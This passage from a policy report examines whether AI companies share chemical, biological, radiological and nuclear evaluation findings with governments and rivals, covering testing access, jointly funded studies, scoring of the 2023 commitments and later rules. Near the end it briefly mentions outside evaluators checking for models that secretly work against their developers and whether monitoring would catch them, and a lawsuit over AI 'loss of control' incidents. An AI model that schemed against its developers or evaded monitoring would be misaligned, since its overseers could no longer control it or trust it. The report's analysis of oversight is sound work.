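This access turned out to depend on the US government. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported in September that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them. By 12 October the administration had dropped its request that the companies withhold unreleased models from the institute, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), a Reuters story based on the Telegraph's reporting. British testing can apparently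 continue, but the companies' willingness to share did not guarantee it.

### Research with shared funding

Research that several parties pay for avoids some of the difficulties of sharing, because the results don't belong to one company and publishing them needn't expose trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a wet-lab study that the Forum funded with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. This was apparently Active Site's trial, whose results are now public.

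The trial found no significant advantage from models on its main outcome, so it doesn't show how the Forum's members would have reacted to an alarming result. It also tested models that were already on sale or about to be. The 2023 promise was more relevant to what companies find in their own labs before a release. Jointly funded studies are usually too slow to finish by then.

The Forum also supported the bacterial benchmark that Ackerman and colleagues described. According to its announcement, the dataset and associated papers would be released only after a review of whether publishing them could help an attacker. Such a review lets researchers share a method while withholding the questions.

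In October 2026, Scale AI and a government agency shared a result in chemistry, where public evidence is scarce. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions with both peaceful and harmful applications. Scale AI tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. The models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. They usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use.

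Scale's research lead said the researchers wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get. The reported scores are for models working alone, so readers can't tell from them whether a novice would have done as well with a search engine. Still, Scale and CAISSI have given other developers a chemistry result to compare with their own, which few other projects have done.

The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab is much larger. The government announced it in October 2026 with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Despite some descriptions of it as company funding, the companies' part isn't cash. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reproduces the government's announcement, gives the breakdown:

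| Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million in funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaboration, and possibly access to its models |

Credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, because each company sets the price of its own model. They are still useful to a laboratory that needs to run models a lot.

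The lab will start with detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. This work might reduce the harm from an attack whether or not a model helped the attacker, but it doesn't involve sharing test results, and the announcement doesn't commit the companies to disclosing any. Scientists who work closely with the newest models may still notice dangerous abilities.

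The UK has put more money into testing as well. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reports an extra 120 million for the AI Security Institute as part of the same package. (The article gives the sums in euros, but its dollar conversion fits pounds.)

### What has reached the public

Companies have published some fairly uncomfortable CBRN results, including those from Anthropic's planning trial with Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's finding on radiological weapons. Amazon's disclosure weakens the argument that dangerous results must stay secret, because a company can often disclose that a problem exists without explaining how to exploit it.

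The UK government has published findings too. In December 2025 its AI Security Institute reported that non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute tested this in a real laboratory. The institute also found that models were significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments.

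This is more worrying than the result of Active Site's trial, but the two don't contradict each other, because writing a feasible protocol is an early step and Active Site measured whether people could finish the work. The institute also claims that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model, but that doesn't show how many would have succeeded without one.

The institute drew these findings from two years of testing. They help the public see where the technology is heading, but they are less useful for learning what a particular company found about a particular model.

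### Scoring the 2023 promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 signatories against 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the eight commitments. They counted only what the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed about 76% of the time, and the whole team discussed the scores on which they disagreed.

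The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. These totals cover much that is unrelated to weapons, including watermarking. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images got the points automatically.

Four indicators concerned information sharing.

| Indicator | Companies with a point | Main basis for the point |
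|---|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 | Evidence of sharing beyond public disclosure |
| Shares information with government | 2 of 16 | OpenAI's and Anthropic's US testing agreements |
| Belongs to a forum or similar mechanism | 16 of 16 | Membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium |
| Forum shares information on risks | 7 of 16 | Mostly membership of the Frontier Model Forum |

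The average for this group was also 53%, but almost half of the points came from belonging to the consortium. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies used the consortium to give the government non-public information. Without the membership indicator, the average falls to 37.5%.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but the company may still have acted. Only the sixth commitment required public reports, so a company could have regularly briefed officials on a CBRN finding, never mentioned it in public, and scored zero for sharing with government. Some companies may not be free to disclose such a briefing because the information is classified or belongs partly to someone else.

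A point doesn't prove much about whether a company shared CBRN findings either. OpenAI and Anthropic earned their points for agreements that let the government examine their models, regardless of what the companies and the government later shared. Six of the seven companies with a point for sharing risks through a forum were members of the Frontier Model Forum, which didn't announce its sharing agreement until three months after the cut-off.

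Asking the companies directly hasn't settled whether they have shared what they found. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier check by MIT Technology Review, which contacted the first seven signatories in 2024. Six replied, and the magazine found evidence of red-teaming and watermarking but less evidence of progress on sharing information.

Some companies may also have had little to share because they hadn't tested for every risk. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for red-teaming every risk area in the first commitment, which included biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Others had tested for some of these risks. Meta, for example, had run its trial on biological and chemical attacks.

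### Why do firms hold back?

Companies most readily cite security as their reason for withholding findings, and it is a good one, since each additional recipient of a dangerous finding might leak it. But that is a reason to share less detail with fewer people, and a company can still warn a government that its model gives dangerous help without passing on the model's answers.

Competition law is a second obstacle to sharing. To address this, the Forum limited its agreement to serious safety and security risks and set legal rules for sharing. Members have been sharing under those rules since 2025, so competition law no longer seems a sufficient excuse for them, though it may still deter companies outside the Forum.

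Trade secrets are harder to protect, since a detailed CBRN finding may also reveal how a developer trained or tested its model. The Forum's rules on permitted uses are meant to stop recipients from exploiting such details, but it is hard to tell whether an engineer who has read a rival's report used it to improve a product.

Liability may discourage companies from making the most important disclosures. If a company warns others that its model can help someone make a weapon and then releases it, the warning is evidence that the company knew. Companies have reason to take lawsuits seriously, since California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The reported claims didn't concern CBRN weapons.

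The Frontier Model Forum wants clearer legal protection for companies that share information responsibly. It also recommends that voluntary sharing not trigger a duty to report to a regulator, because such a duty would make companies share less. That is probably true, but the exemption could leave six competitors knowing about a dangerous ability while no government does. A narrower rule might protect sharing while still requiring companies to report their most serious findings.

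Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments state exactly what a company has to do and what evidence would show that it had done it, with a public report after six months, for example. Companies would still have the same reasons for secrecy, but it would be easier to tell a company that shared in confidence from one that did nothing.

### What do later rules require?

Governments have added several rules and voluntary agreements since 2023. The table shows whether each requires companies to share CBRN findings.

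| Measure | Must companies share CBRN findings? | With whom? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Yes, red-teaming results for the most powerful models, until its repeal in January 2025 | US government |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Not specifically; companies promised to share sensitive safety details "as appropriate" | Trusted bodies, including home governments |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Yes, for companies that sign its safety chapter | The EU's AI Office |
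| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Yes, as summaries of risk assessments, with some redactions allowed | The public and a state emergency agency |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | No | – |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No such duty reported | – |

The two newest American measures address dangers other than chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme for examining models before release. Agencies decide which models the scheme covers by testing the models' cyber abilities, so it wouldn't cover a model that was dangerous only in biology. The White House finalised the scheme in August but hadn't published it when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing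 AI models remains hidden*.

The September accord encourages companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI has since given four outside organisations access to its models and records. The tasks ITPro describes for them include looking for models that secretly work against their developers and checking whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch such models, but no CBRN tests.

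A new American task force also said in October 2026 that developers must report security incidents involving their models. But finding a dangerous ability during testing may not count as an incident, because nobody has misused the model and nothing has gone wrong.

In 2024, a company whose testers found that a sufficiently powerful unreleased model made it much easier to plan a biological attack would have had to report that result to the US government. None of the federal measures in the table requires this now. A company that has signed the EU code must cover such a finding in its report to the AI Office before selling the model in Europe, and a large developer covered by SB 53 must publish at least a summary of its risk assessment. No measure in the table requires a company to warn its competitors, so whether they hear about the finding before release depends on whether the company chooses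 to use the Forum's channel.
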